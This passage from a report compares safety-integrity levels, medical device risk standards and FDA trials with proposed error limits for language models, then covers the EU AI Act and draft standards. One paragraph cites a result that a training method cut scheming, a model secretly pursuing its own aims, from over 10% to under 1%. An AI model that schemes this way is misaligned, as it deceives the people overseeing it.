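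Bishop says there is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to particular failure rates, and tests the link on a real project. The program had 200,000 lines of new code, and its developers followed a process that complied with SIL 1. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated, from the rate at which they were still finding faults, that one or two dangerous ones remained when the final tests began.

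To turn that into a failure rate, he used a worst-case formula. A fault that causes frequent failures will probably show up in testing, and a fault that almost never causes one does little harm. The worst fault is in between, with an average time to failure equal to the length of the test. If testing lasts *T* hours, each fault present at the start will add at most 1/(*eT*) failures per hour on average afterwards, where *e* is about 2.718. The final tests lasted 1,060 hours, so in the worst case there would be a dangerous failure every 2,880 hours on average with one dangerous fault, or every 1,440 hours with two. SIL 1 requires an average of at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

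The formula is pessimistic by design, and the equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even Bishop's most optimistic estimate, which he calls unjustified, was 14,000 hours. The system was still safe enough for its purpose, because other safeguards limited the harm from its failures. The team followed the SIL 1 process and probably still missed the target by a wide margin, though one project can't show how often that happens.

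A list of techniques that ignores program size can't guarantee a failure rate. Bishop notes that the number of faults tends to grow with the amount of code, so the same techniques might leave 3 faults in a program of 1,000 lines and 3,000 in one of a million lines.

Redmill raises several more problems:

- A safety function can create hazards of its own. A fire-suppression system might release smothering gas into a room full of people when there is no fire.
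- Suppliers advertise "SIL 3" components, although a SIL belongs to a function in a particular system. A component that is safe in one system may be dangerous in another.
- Standards derive SILs differently. IEC 61508 looks at how much risk the function has to remove, while a 1994 guideline for cars looks at how hard the vehicle would be to control after a failure.
- Engineers choose the SIL when they write the requirements, but they learn what is reasonably practicable only during design. The SIL can therefore fix the level of risk before anyone has applied the ALARP test.

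Redmill wants to keep SILs. He thinks a careful process justifies more confidence in a system, even though it rarely proves that the system meets its target. That seems right, and it doesn't affect the first half of the method. The calculation that gave 0.0005 for the shutdown is sound if its inputs are, but the claim that a particular piece of software achieves that figure is the weak point.

### Do SILs work for language models?

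Railway engineers call the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous event, per hour and per function, the "tolerable hazard rate", and they use the same bands as the right-hand column above. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the system that keeps trains off conflicting routes is SIL 4, and door control is SIL 3. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, write that AI models are typically designed for 80–99% accuracy, which falls short of what SILs require. They say this is why railways don't currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track.

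The gap is real, but the comparison mixes two units, because accuracy is measured per image and a hazard rate is measured per hour. A camera system that checks the track once a second with 99% accuracy makes 36 mistakes an hour. Many will be false alarms, or misses that the next image corrects. To get a hazard rate, engineers need to know which mistakes are dangerous and how long they last.

If the system is only a backup that has to act less than once a year, the same model rates much better. Missing 1 obstacle in 100 gives a failure probability of 0.01, which is within the SIL 1 band. Missing 20 in 100 gives 0.2, which is outside every band. To claim SIL 1, the railway would also have to show that the model was developed rigorously enough.

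The pharmacy's assistant has the opposite problem. It gives two million answers a year, so the on-demand column doesn't apply, even though its limit of fewer than 1 serious fabrication in 1,000 answers would match SIL 3 there. Under the earlier assumptions about how customers behave, fabrications at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would injure ten people a year, or one every 876 hours, which is more than 100 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. The comparison is harsh, since the assistant serves a whole country and a SIL usually applies to a function in one train or one plant. Still, a company that advertised its chatbot as "SIL 3" based on a rate per answer would badly mislead its customers.

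*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives two reasons why the method doesn't carry over to machine learning. First, AI fails in new and unpredictable ways, so nobody can put numbers on the failures and decide how much risk is tolerable. Second, many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in conventional software, such as formal proofs and comprehensive testing, don't work on machine learning models. An engineer can work out what a conventional program will do by reading its design, but can't do the same for a machine learning model, because its design determines only how the model learns.

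The second argument is better, and it removes the basis for assigning software a SIL. The first is too broad, as is the Frontier Model Forum's similar case against risk thresholds. The first argument holds for general-purpose models, which Khlaaf recommends assessing separately for each intended use. But once a company has settled on one use, it can often count the failures.

Language models also make it hard to separate random from systematic failures. Their errors look random because they usually generate each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a correct answer today and a wrong one tomorrow. A company can measure how often this happens, but the underlying causes are systematic. A gap in the training data affects every copy of the model, and a new version or a different mix of questions can suddenly change the error rate.

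*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a failure surface that varies over time, and argues that it makes the usual calculations of average time between failures insufficient. For advanced AI, the paper recommends estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. SILs are already such bands, though no developer today could come close to showing that a language model meets the strictest ones.

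Conventional safety software needs failure rates too low to measure, so its developers rely on inspecting the code and following a rigorous process. Developers can't read a chatbot's behavior from its design, but they can often test whether it meets its limits, because those limits are loose enough and the chatbot produces thousands of answers that people can check. A measured failure rate can therefore partly replace the rigorous process, as long as someone measures it again after each change.

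### Putting the SIL on something simpler

IEC 61508 recommends keeping a safety function separate from the equipment it protects against. Suppose a language model reads prescriptions for the pharmacy chain's dispensing robots, and a short conventional program rejects any dose above a fixed maximum for that drug. The engineers can treat the model as the source of the hazard and assign the SIL to the program. They can inspect the program line by line, and it should contain few faults because it is short.

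They still need to know how often the model gets a dose dangerously wrong. If it happens every day, the program is in frequent use and has to meet the stricter hourly rates, as the shutdown did when the controller stuck every day. The program would stop a tenfold overdose but miss a normal dose of the wrong drug. It might also reject an unusually high dose that a patient needs, which illustrates Redmill's point that safety functions can create hazards.

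This arrangement works better for unsafe tool calls than for fabrications. A program can check the size of a payment or a dose before the call runs, but it has no simple rule for spotting a plausible false statement about a drug's side effects.

### The standards are unfinished

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and wasn't written with today's AI in mind. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, offers guidance on using AI in safety-related systems. According to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, it is a stopgap until a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is ready. They report that TR 5469 recommends architectural safeguards and monitoring during operation, and warns that some traditional checks, such as measuring how much of a program the tests have run (code coverage), don't work on AI.

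IEC is also preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 and lists a clarification on AI among the changes. The draft of the first part, which the British standards body BSI released for comment, divides AI software into classes. Class I is AI that developers can handle with existing safety standards, and IEC 61508 applies to it directly. Class II needs extra methods, and IEC 61508 applies to it only in combination with TS 22440. A language model is very unlikely to be in class I, because so many of the existing techniques fail on it.

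TS 22440, which contains the missing AI requirements, is far from settled. Its third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. The software part of IEC 61508, which refers to those requirements, was further along, and IEC registered its final draft for approval in June. It may therefore be published before TS 22440.

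### SILs for the most advanced models

Some safety researchers see promise in the idea despite these problems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine safety cases for the most advanced AI models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Feakins et al. suggest that the levels in developers' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, could be analogous to SILs. They acknowledge the "long-standing reservations" about SILs, but think that equivalent industry standards for AI could clarify which metrics developers follow.

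A SIL specifies how often a safeguard may fail, while an AI Safety Level is mostly a capability threshold. A standard could complete the analogy by stating how often the safeguards at each AI Safety Level may let a dangerous request through.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate what a figure might look like with a result from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research. The two organizations reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%, which is at least a tenfold reduction. A safeguard that fails one time in ten also cuts accidents tenfold, and that is the weakest performance that counts as SIL 1. The comparison is loose because the training changes the model itself rather than adding a separate safeguard, but it gives some idea of how far such methods are from SIL 3 or SIL 4.

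Catastrophic risks create a further difficulty because engineers usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of wiping out humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem, since a developer may deploy a system once reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it gained. This isn't convincing, because no cost can be out of proportion to an infinite harm, so the developer could never stop reducing the risk. HSE answers more directly that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood".

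Other experts doubt that AI is ready for numbers of this kind. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a 2025 meeting at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries joined AI developers and officials. The paper covers their discussion of probabilistic limits under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants raised the Frontier Model Forum's point about novelty and the lack of accident data, and added that people can use advanced AI for almost anything. They also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgments behind it.

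Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a fair answer to the complaint about novelty, and HSE took its limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers from its own earlier work on nuclear power stations. But engineers can estimate how often each of a reactor's pumps, valves and relays fails, then combine the results. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network can't be divided into parts in this way. A developer worried about a catastrophe that has never happened therefore has neither a count of past events nor a set of parts with known failure rates.

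## How do medical device makers decide that a device is safe enough?

Medical device makers weigh a device's risks against its benefits, because the people it diagnoses or treats might be worse off without it. Engineers only need to ask how often an emergency shutdown may fail, because its only purpose is to prevent an accident. For some medical devices, a regulator turns part of the judgment about risks and benefits into a number that the results of a clinical trial have to beat.

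### ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" (quoted in Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*). A device can therefore hurt some patients and still count as safe. The standard doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable, as Cristal Standards' *Understanding the Importance of ISO 14971* (2011) noted of an earlier edition. The 2019 edition, published in the US as AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), also specifies a process and leaves the acceptable level to the manufacturer.

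The manufacturer's top management first approves a policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, this policy covers all of the company's products, while a separate plan for each device contains the criteria themselves. One of the institute's sample policies is that no device may create a risk of catastrophic harm, such as death, though the institute warns that this could keep some devices off the market. The sample in Medical Device HQ's *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019* is more flexible. Under it, designers must reduce each risk as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and bring it below a limit based on the state of the art.

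Another of the Johner Institute's examples is that manufacturers must ignore cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk, which the institute says regulation already requires. This is stricter than HSE's ALARP test, which takes cost into account.

For example, the maker of an app that suggests insulin doses to people with diabetes might state in its plan that a risk of hospitalization is acceptable if it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients a year. (This figure is invented.)

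The engineers list the hazards, one of which is a dangerously high suggestion. They estimate that this happens once in 10,000 suggestions, that patients follow 1 in 5 of those without noticing the error, and that 1 in 10 of those patients need hospital treatment. That makes one hospitalization per 500,000 suggestions. A patient who gets four suggestions a day gets 1,460 a year, so the annual risk of hospitalization is about 1 in 340, which is too high.

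The engineers then add a cap on the dose. It blocks 9 in 10 of the dangerous suggestions and lowers the risk to about 1 in 3,400, an acceptable residual risk. Like the pharmacy's dose check, the cap could block a dose that someone needs, so the engineers add that to the list of hazards. If a risk were still too high and no practicable control remained, the maker could accept it only by showing that the benefit outweighed it.

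Last, the maker looks at all the residual risks together. If the app has 20 of them, each with a 1 in 3,400 chance a year of putting a patient in hospital, about 1 patient in 170 will be hospitalized each year, even though every risk passed on its own. The app is still a large improvement if patients who work out their own doses are hospitalized at a rate of 1 in 50. If their rate is 1 in 500, the app makes them less safe and would need some other large benefit to justify its use.

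Engineers working on AI outside medicine may soon follow a similar process. According to VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), a new European standard, EN 18228, extends ISO 14971's approach to fundamental rights such as privacy.

### Fixing a number before the trial

The app's maker could get its estimates badly wrong, so regulators often want to see a trial. The maker has to define success before the trial starts, usually after discussing it with the regulator. There are two common ways to do this:

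- A performance goal is a fixed score that the device has to beat, such as detecting more than 75% of cases.
- A non-inferiority margin is the largest amount by which the device may be worse than existing care. Researchers use one when they compare the device with a control group.

In both cases, the confidence bound has to meet the threshold. Suppose a device detects 80 of 100 cases in a trial where the goal is 75%. The observed rate is above the goal, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 71%, so the device fails. The pharmacy's limit works the same way, but it applies to errors, so the upper bound on the error rate has to be within the limit.

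### A trial with performance goals

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment helps. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, software that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take the photographs, and the software decides, with no eye specialist checking the result, whether the patient should see one.

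The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 US primary care sites in 2017. Staff with four hours of training took the photographs for the software. Expert photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same eyes, and three specialists at a reading center graded them without knowing the software's results. The company that made the software paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and blocked the company's access to it until the data were final.

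Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. The trial had to meet a goal for each:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Goal that the lower confidence bound had to beat | 75% | 77.5% |
| Performance the researchers planned for | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Lower confidence bound | 81.8% | 88.3% |

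The paper's abstract compares the results with the figures in the second row, and this comparison is easy to misread. The researchers used those figures to make the trial large enough that software with a true sensitivity of 85% would probably pass. The lower bound for sensitivity was 81.8%, so the trial gives strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75% but not that it is above 85%.

In effect, the limit on misbehavior was that the software could miss up to 25% of people with the disease. It missed 25 of the 198 people who had it, or about 13%, with an upper confidence bound of about 18%.

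The more people with the disease a trial includes, the lower the score the software needs to pass. With 198, it had to detect about 81% of them to show with confidence that its true detection rate was above 75%. With 50 it would have needed 88%, and with 1,000 about 78%. A company that wants to release a mediocre product therefore has a reason to pay for a large trial, whereas a zero-tolerance limit creates the opposite incentive.

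Forty participants in the trial had no complete grade from the reading center. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would fall to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, which still passes. In another 33 cases, the software reported that the photographs weren't good enough. Ten of those people had the disease, and counting them as misses would lower sensitivity to about 83%. Anyone setting a limit for a chatbot also has to decide whether to count the questions it declines to answer as failures.

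An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the 10-point drop, including photographs taken by less experienced staff and a tougher reference standard. A company that sets its limit using a developer's benchmark should expect a drop too, though its size will vary.

Letting a diagnostic device miss a quarter of cases is easier to justify because fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye exams. In three earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same standard. The cases the software missed were also mostly milder, and it detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who would check the eye before treating it.

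The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, authorized IDx-DR in 2018, partly because of this trial. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. Makers of later systems have run similar trials. For example, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a system called AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients in total.

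### A trial with a non-inferiority margin

In Sweden's breast screening program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard method or screening with AI. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

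The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Some are cancers that a radiologist missed. The margin was 20%, so the upper confidence bound on the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's rate had to be below 1.2.

Interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI passed narrowly. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, which would mean about one more for every 3,200 women screened.

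The pass was narrow because the trial had few interval cancers, not because the AI did badly. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so there were about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. With so few, the AI group needed roughly 11% fewer interval cancers than the control group to pass. If the two methods had been equal, a trial with this many cancers would have passed only about one time in five.

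The secondary results also favored AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

With a margin of 10%, the trial would have failed on the same data. With a margin of 5%, it would have needed around eight million women, more than live in Sweden, to have an 80% chance of passing if the two methods were equally good. The choice of margin therefore depends partly on how much extra harm is judged tolerable and partly on how many people are available for the trial.

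A device can also get measurably worse in one respect and still be non-inferior. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes an AI system that found more cancers than the first human reader (9.33 per 1,000 women versus 7.54) but also called back more women for further tests (6.5% versus 5.5%). Its specificity was non-inferior because the study allowed a margin of 5%. That may well be a good trade, but a hospital that read only the word "non-inferior" wouldn't know that the system would call back one more woman in every hundred.

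### What does weighing benefits allow?

If a regulator had a fixed rule that no eye screening device may miss more than 10% of cases, IDx-DR would have failed with its sensitivity of 87%, and patients might have been worse off. Suppose that of 1,000 people with retinal damage, 450 go to a specialist who detects 73% of cases. The specialist would find about 330 of them. The software would find 870 if it screened all 1,000. Even if it replaced specialists entirely, it would find more cases than they do as long as it screened more than about 380 of the 1,000.

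Weighing benefits therefore lets a regulator accept a device with a high error rate when the alternative is worse, and reject one with a low error rate when it adds little, neither of which a fixed ceiling allows. The pharmacy's second limit, on wrongful refusals, partly accounts for benefits because it counts an unanswered question as a harm.

But the result depends heavily on which specialist the device is compared with, so a manufacturer can cheat by choosing a weak one. Software that detects 50% of cases does better than a specialist who detects 33% but worse than one who detects 73%. Both specialist figures come from published studies, so a company could use the lower one without making anything up.

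A device's average benefit also may not show which patients benefit. In the IDx-DR trial, 10% of participants with analyzable results had lenses that were cloudy or couldn't be graded, compared with 48% of those without analyzable results. If software works less often for people with cataracts, they are less likely to benefit from it, even when the average benefit is high.

Another problem is deciding what counts as a benefit. Under ISO 14971, benefits are good effects on a person's health, the management of patients, or public health. A company using AI may be tempted to count its own savings, as the bank did when it weighed saved staff time against mistaken refunds. That was reasonable because the bank paid for both. Using the same savings to justify misleading customers would be an abuse, because the customers would bear the harm.

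Companies can also claim a benefit before launch and never check it. The pharmacy chain could argue for a looser limit on its assistant's fabrications because some parents would otherwise guess the dose. That may be true, but to rely on it, the chain would need to estimate how many parents guess and how often they get it wrong, then check after launch whether fewer parents guess. The chain would also be wise to cap serious fabrications at a level that no claimed benefit can raise.

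### Limits for updates that don't exist yet

A trial tests one version of a device, but AI developers like to update their models often. If every update needed a new review, patients could wait a long time for improvements. To avoid this, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and the tests they must pass. The agency reviews the plan along with the original device.

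FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including the performance an update must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

The maker of an eye screening system might plan to retrain it every year on new photographs. The plan could allow a new version to replace the old one only if, on photographs the developers have never used, the lower confidence bounds are above 82% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity. If a version passes, the company can release it without a new application. Adding glaucoma detection would almost certainly require a new application, because the plan has to stay within the device's intended use.

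Small declines in performance can add up if each update is compared only with the version before it. Suppose a plan lets each version miss up to 10% more cases than the previous one. A system that starts by missing 12.6% of cases could miss 24.6% after seven updates, even though every update passed. A fixed performance floor prevents this. The FDA has a partial safeguard for devices it clears as equivalent to an existing product. The manufacturer must compare its device with the version of that product from before any updates under a plan, unless the agency has cleared the updated version in a later application.

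The FDA issued the current version of its final guidance in August 2025 (FDA, 2025). The guidance consists of recommendations, but a company that departs from its authorized plan will probably need to submit a new application. Each manufacturer and the agency's reviewers decide the performance figures. The FDA also proposed broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life, which was still a draft in May 2025 (Greenlight Guru, *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices*, 2025).

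Few manufacturers use these plans. Only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one, according to a research letter summarized in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers were still unidentified.

The idea is useful outside medicine, perhaps more so. A bank or pharmacy that rents a language model may get a new version every few months. The company could write down which tests a new version has to pass before customers use it, and do so before anyone is excited about the new model or under pressure to switch.

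### Generative AI devices in 2026

The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, its parent department told MedTech Dive for an article published in September. The agency has given a few generative AI devices "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but doesn't allow a company to sell the device. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced this status for software that drafts radiology reports.

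Some generative tools reach patients through an FDA pilot program that lets companies launch without prior authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The agency does not oversee general-purpose chatbots, even though many people ask them about their health.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that requests comments and is explicitly not guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the FDA's proposal would grade a device on two scales. The first is autonomy, which runs from giving information to acting without supervision. The second is how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz compares these scales to ISO 14971's probability and severity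 of harm. The comparison works if autonomy stands for the chance that nobody catches an error, but it doesn't account for how often the device makes errors, which someone still has to measure.

The FDA is considering measuring a device's errors in two stages, inspired by how doctors qualify. The device would first undergo standardized tests, then have to perform well on real patients' data or in a clinic. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the second stage wouldn't always require a prospective clinical study and could use expert reviewers instead.

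The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This makes some sense for a system with too many possible inputs to test. But patients would be exposed to errors that a larger trial might have found, so the exchange is fair only if the monitoring happens and the agency acts on the results. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be". Lenz says that the FDA has offered this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to go through with it.

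Her more basic criticism is that the paper discusses measuring a device against standards but doesn't explain how a manufacturer should work out its acceptance criteria. With IDx-DR, a patient either had the disease or didn't, and two percentages covered most of what mattered. A chatbot that discusses a patient's symptoms can omit a warning, invent a drug interaction or give sound advice to the wrong kind of patient, and each error would need its own definition and limit.

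The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales but warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. British regulators are also still working on their approach, RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported in October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the FDA accepted its first change control plans in 2020, years before it had guidance on them. The first numeric goals for a generative device may similarly come from one company's application, before any general rule exists.

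## What do AI laws and standards require?

Most rules written specifically for AI require an organization to have criteria for acceptable risk but let it choose the numeric limit. A medical device maker, by contrast, usually discusses its performance goal with a regulator before a trial starts.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest | Residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable" |
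| prEN 18228 | Draft European standard | Objective criteria for acceptable risk |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Commitment 4 | Voluntary | Measurable risk tiers and a decision whether to proceed |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | A risk tolerance that the organization chooses |
| California's frontier AI law | In effect since January 2026 | A published framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk |

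None of them sets a maximum rate for fabrications, unsafe tool calls or refusal failures.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. The bank's refund agent is probably not high-risk, and neither is the pharmacy's assistant unless it counts as a medical device. For systems outside the regulated categories, the Act only encourages companies to follow the high-risk requirements.

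Article 9 applies to the provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable".

The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment or how much risk is too much. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that EU lawmakers assessed risk in the abstract when they sorted uses into classes. The Act leaves part of the assessment of concrete risk to the provider or the deployer (the organization that uses the system).

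Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit each system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to a numeric limit. Providers choose the thresholds themselves, but they can't run a test first and then pick thresholds their systems have already met.

Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications, and each one's customers receive 20,000 applications a year from qualified people. One company decides that its software may wrongly reject 2% of them, and the other decides on 10%. That's 400 people a year in one case and 2,000 in the other. A regulator could argue that 10% isn't acceptable, but it couldn't point to a figure in the Act that the company had exceeded. (These figures are invented.)

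The provider must also reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticized similar wording in an earlier draft, "as far as possible", as unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. Their objection still applies. For example, running every application through a second model might be technically feasible and prevent ten wrongful rejections a year, but double the cost of the software. Under HSE's ALARP test, the company could argue that this cost was grossly disproportionate, but the wording of Article 9 doesn't mention cost.

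Providers have more time to work this out than they expected. The original date for most high-risk uses was August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as sorting job applications and credit scoring.
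- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. That seems fair with regard to acceptable risk, because a later deadline doesn't define "acceptable" for providers.

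### The draft standard on risk management

A company can comply with the AI Act without following a European standard, but following one has a legal advantage. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities would then have to prove that the system does not comply.

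The standard for Article 9 will be EN 18228, which builds on ISO 14971. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft, prEN 18228, in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) states in its scope that it requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Its process resembles the one for medical devices, from a management policy for setting criteria to an evaluation of overall residual risk. After release, the provider keeps collecting and reviewing information about the system.

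The draft covers updating the criteria as well as setting them. Providers need to be able to update them because a limit that was ambitious in 2026 may be lax by 2028. But a provider whose software fails a 2% criterion could also raise it to 3% and pass. The requirement that criteria be objective should make this harder. The draft also has an annex on the evidence for criteria, but it is informative, which in a standard means that it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

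If the EU adopts the standard in its current form, a company that chooses its own limit on wrongful rejections, such as 10%, and follows the whole process would be presumed to comply with Article 9. An authority could still challenge the limit, but it would have to prove its case.

The draft also excludes "risk faced by organizations" from its scope. A bank can't use its budget for operational losses as the criterion, because the standard concerns what happens to other people. If a credit-scoring model turns down someone who would have repaid, the relevant loss is the applicant's, which may be a house, and not the small amount of interest the bank would have earned.

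### Can a right have an error rate?

Most product safety standards deal with injuries and damage. EN 18228 also has to cover fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that no other EU product standards of this kind have had to cover these rights, and that this creates new challenges for the organizations that check conformity.

The draft handles this by changing the definition of harm to include both injury to health and any "interference" with a fundamental right, even if nobody is worse off as a result. For example, if the software shows an applicant's medical history to someone without permission to see it, that is a harm even if the applicant gets the job and never finds out. A company therefore can't measure such harms by counting complaints.

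The company can't rely on an average error rate either. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants overall, which is exactly the company's limit. If 5% of those applicants have an employment gap because of a disability, the software could wrongly reject 11.5% of them and only 1.5% of the rest. The company would need a separate limit on the difference between the two groups' error rates.

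The draft also separates absolute rights, which may never be limited, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. For an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, the only acceptable rate of violations seems to be zero. That brings back the problem that zero tolerance rewards companies for not looking for violations.

For a qualified right such as privacy, a court asks whether an interference had a legal basis and was necessary and proportionate. An unlawful search of someone's records is still unlawful if it happens to only 1 person in 10,000. A company can use a rate to measure how often its controls fail, but not to decide whether an interference is justified. The draft's annex on setting criteria for interferences with rights is also only guidance.

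Under the draft's definition, acceptable risk depends on "the current values of society", which a software company isn't well placed to know. The draft describes consultation as useful when setting the criteria, and mentions charities, advocacy groups and ombudspersons as possible representatives of the people affected. Job applicants could in principle have some say in the 2% figure, but only if the company chooses to consult them or their representatives.

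### When will the standard be finished?

Before a European standard is final, national standards bodies collect comments on the draft in a public enquiry. iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the standard, lists 7 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry and 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. Providers would then have about eight months before the first high-risk duties apply.

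SFS (2026) accepted comments in Finland until 9 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November. The outcome doesn't appear to be public yet.

The forecast may slip. According to European Parliament Research, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the high-risk standards in April and August 2025, and only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

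To save time, the standards bodies may skip the formal vote that normally follows a successful enquiry. If they do, they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). So if a disability group objected this summer to how the draft handles acceptable risk, the first edition could come out without addressing the objection. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and it's understandable given the deadlines, but the enquiry is one of the few chances outsiders have to influence a standard that affects people's rights.

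In November, the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about its institutions, asked the European Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models that the pharmacy and the bank might rent. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause harm on a very large scale. A model falls into this group by default if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it.

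Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code's Commitment 4, a developer decides whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

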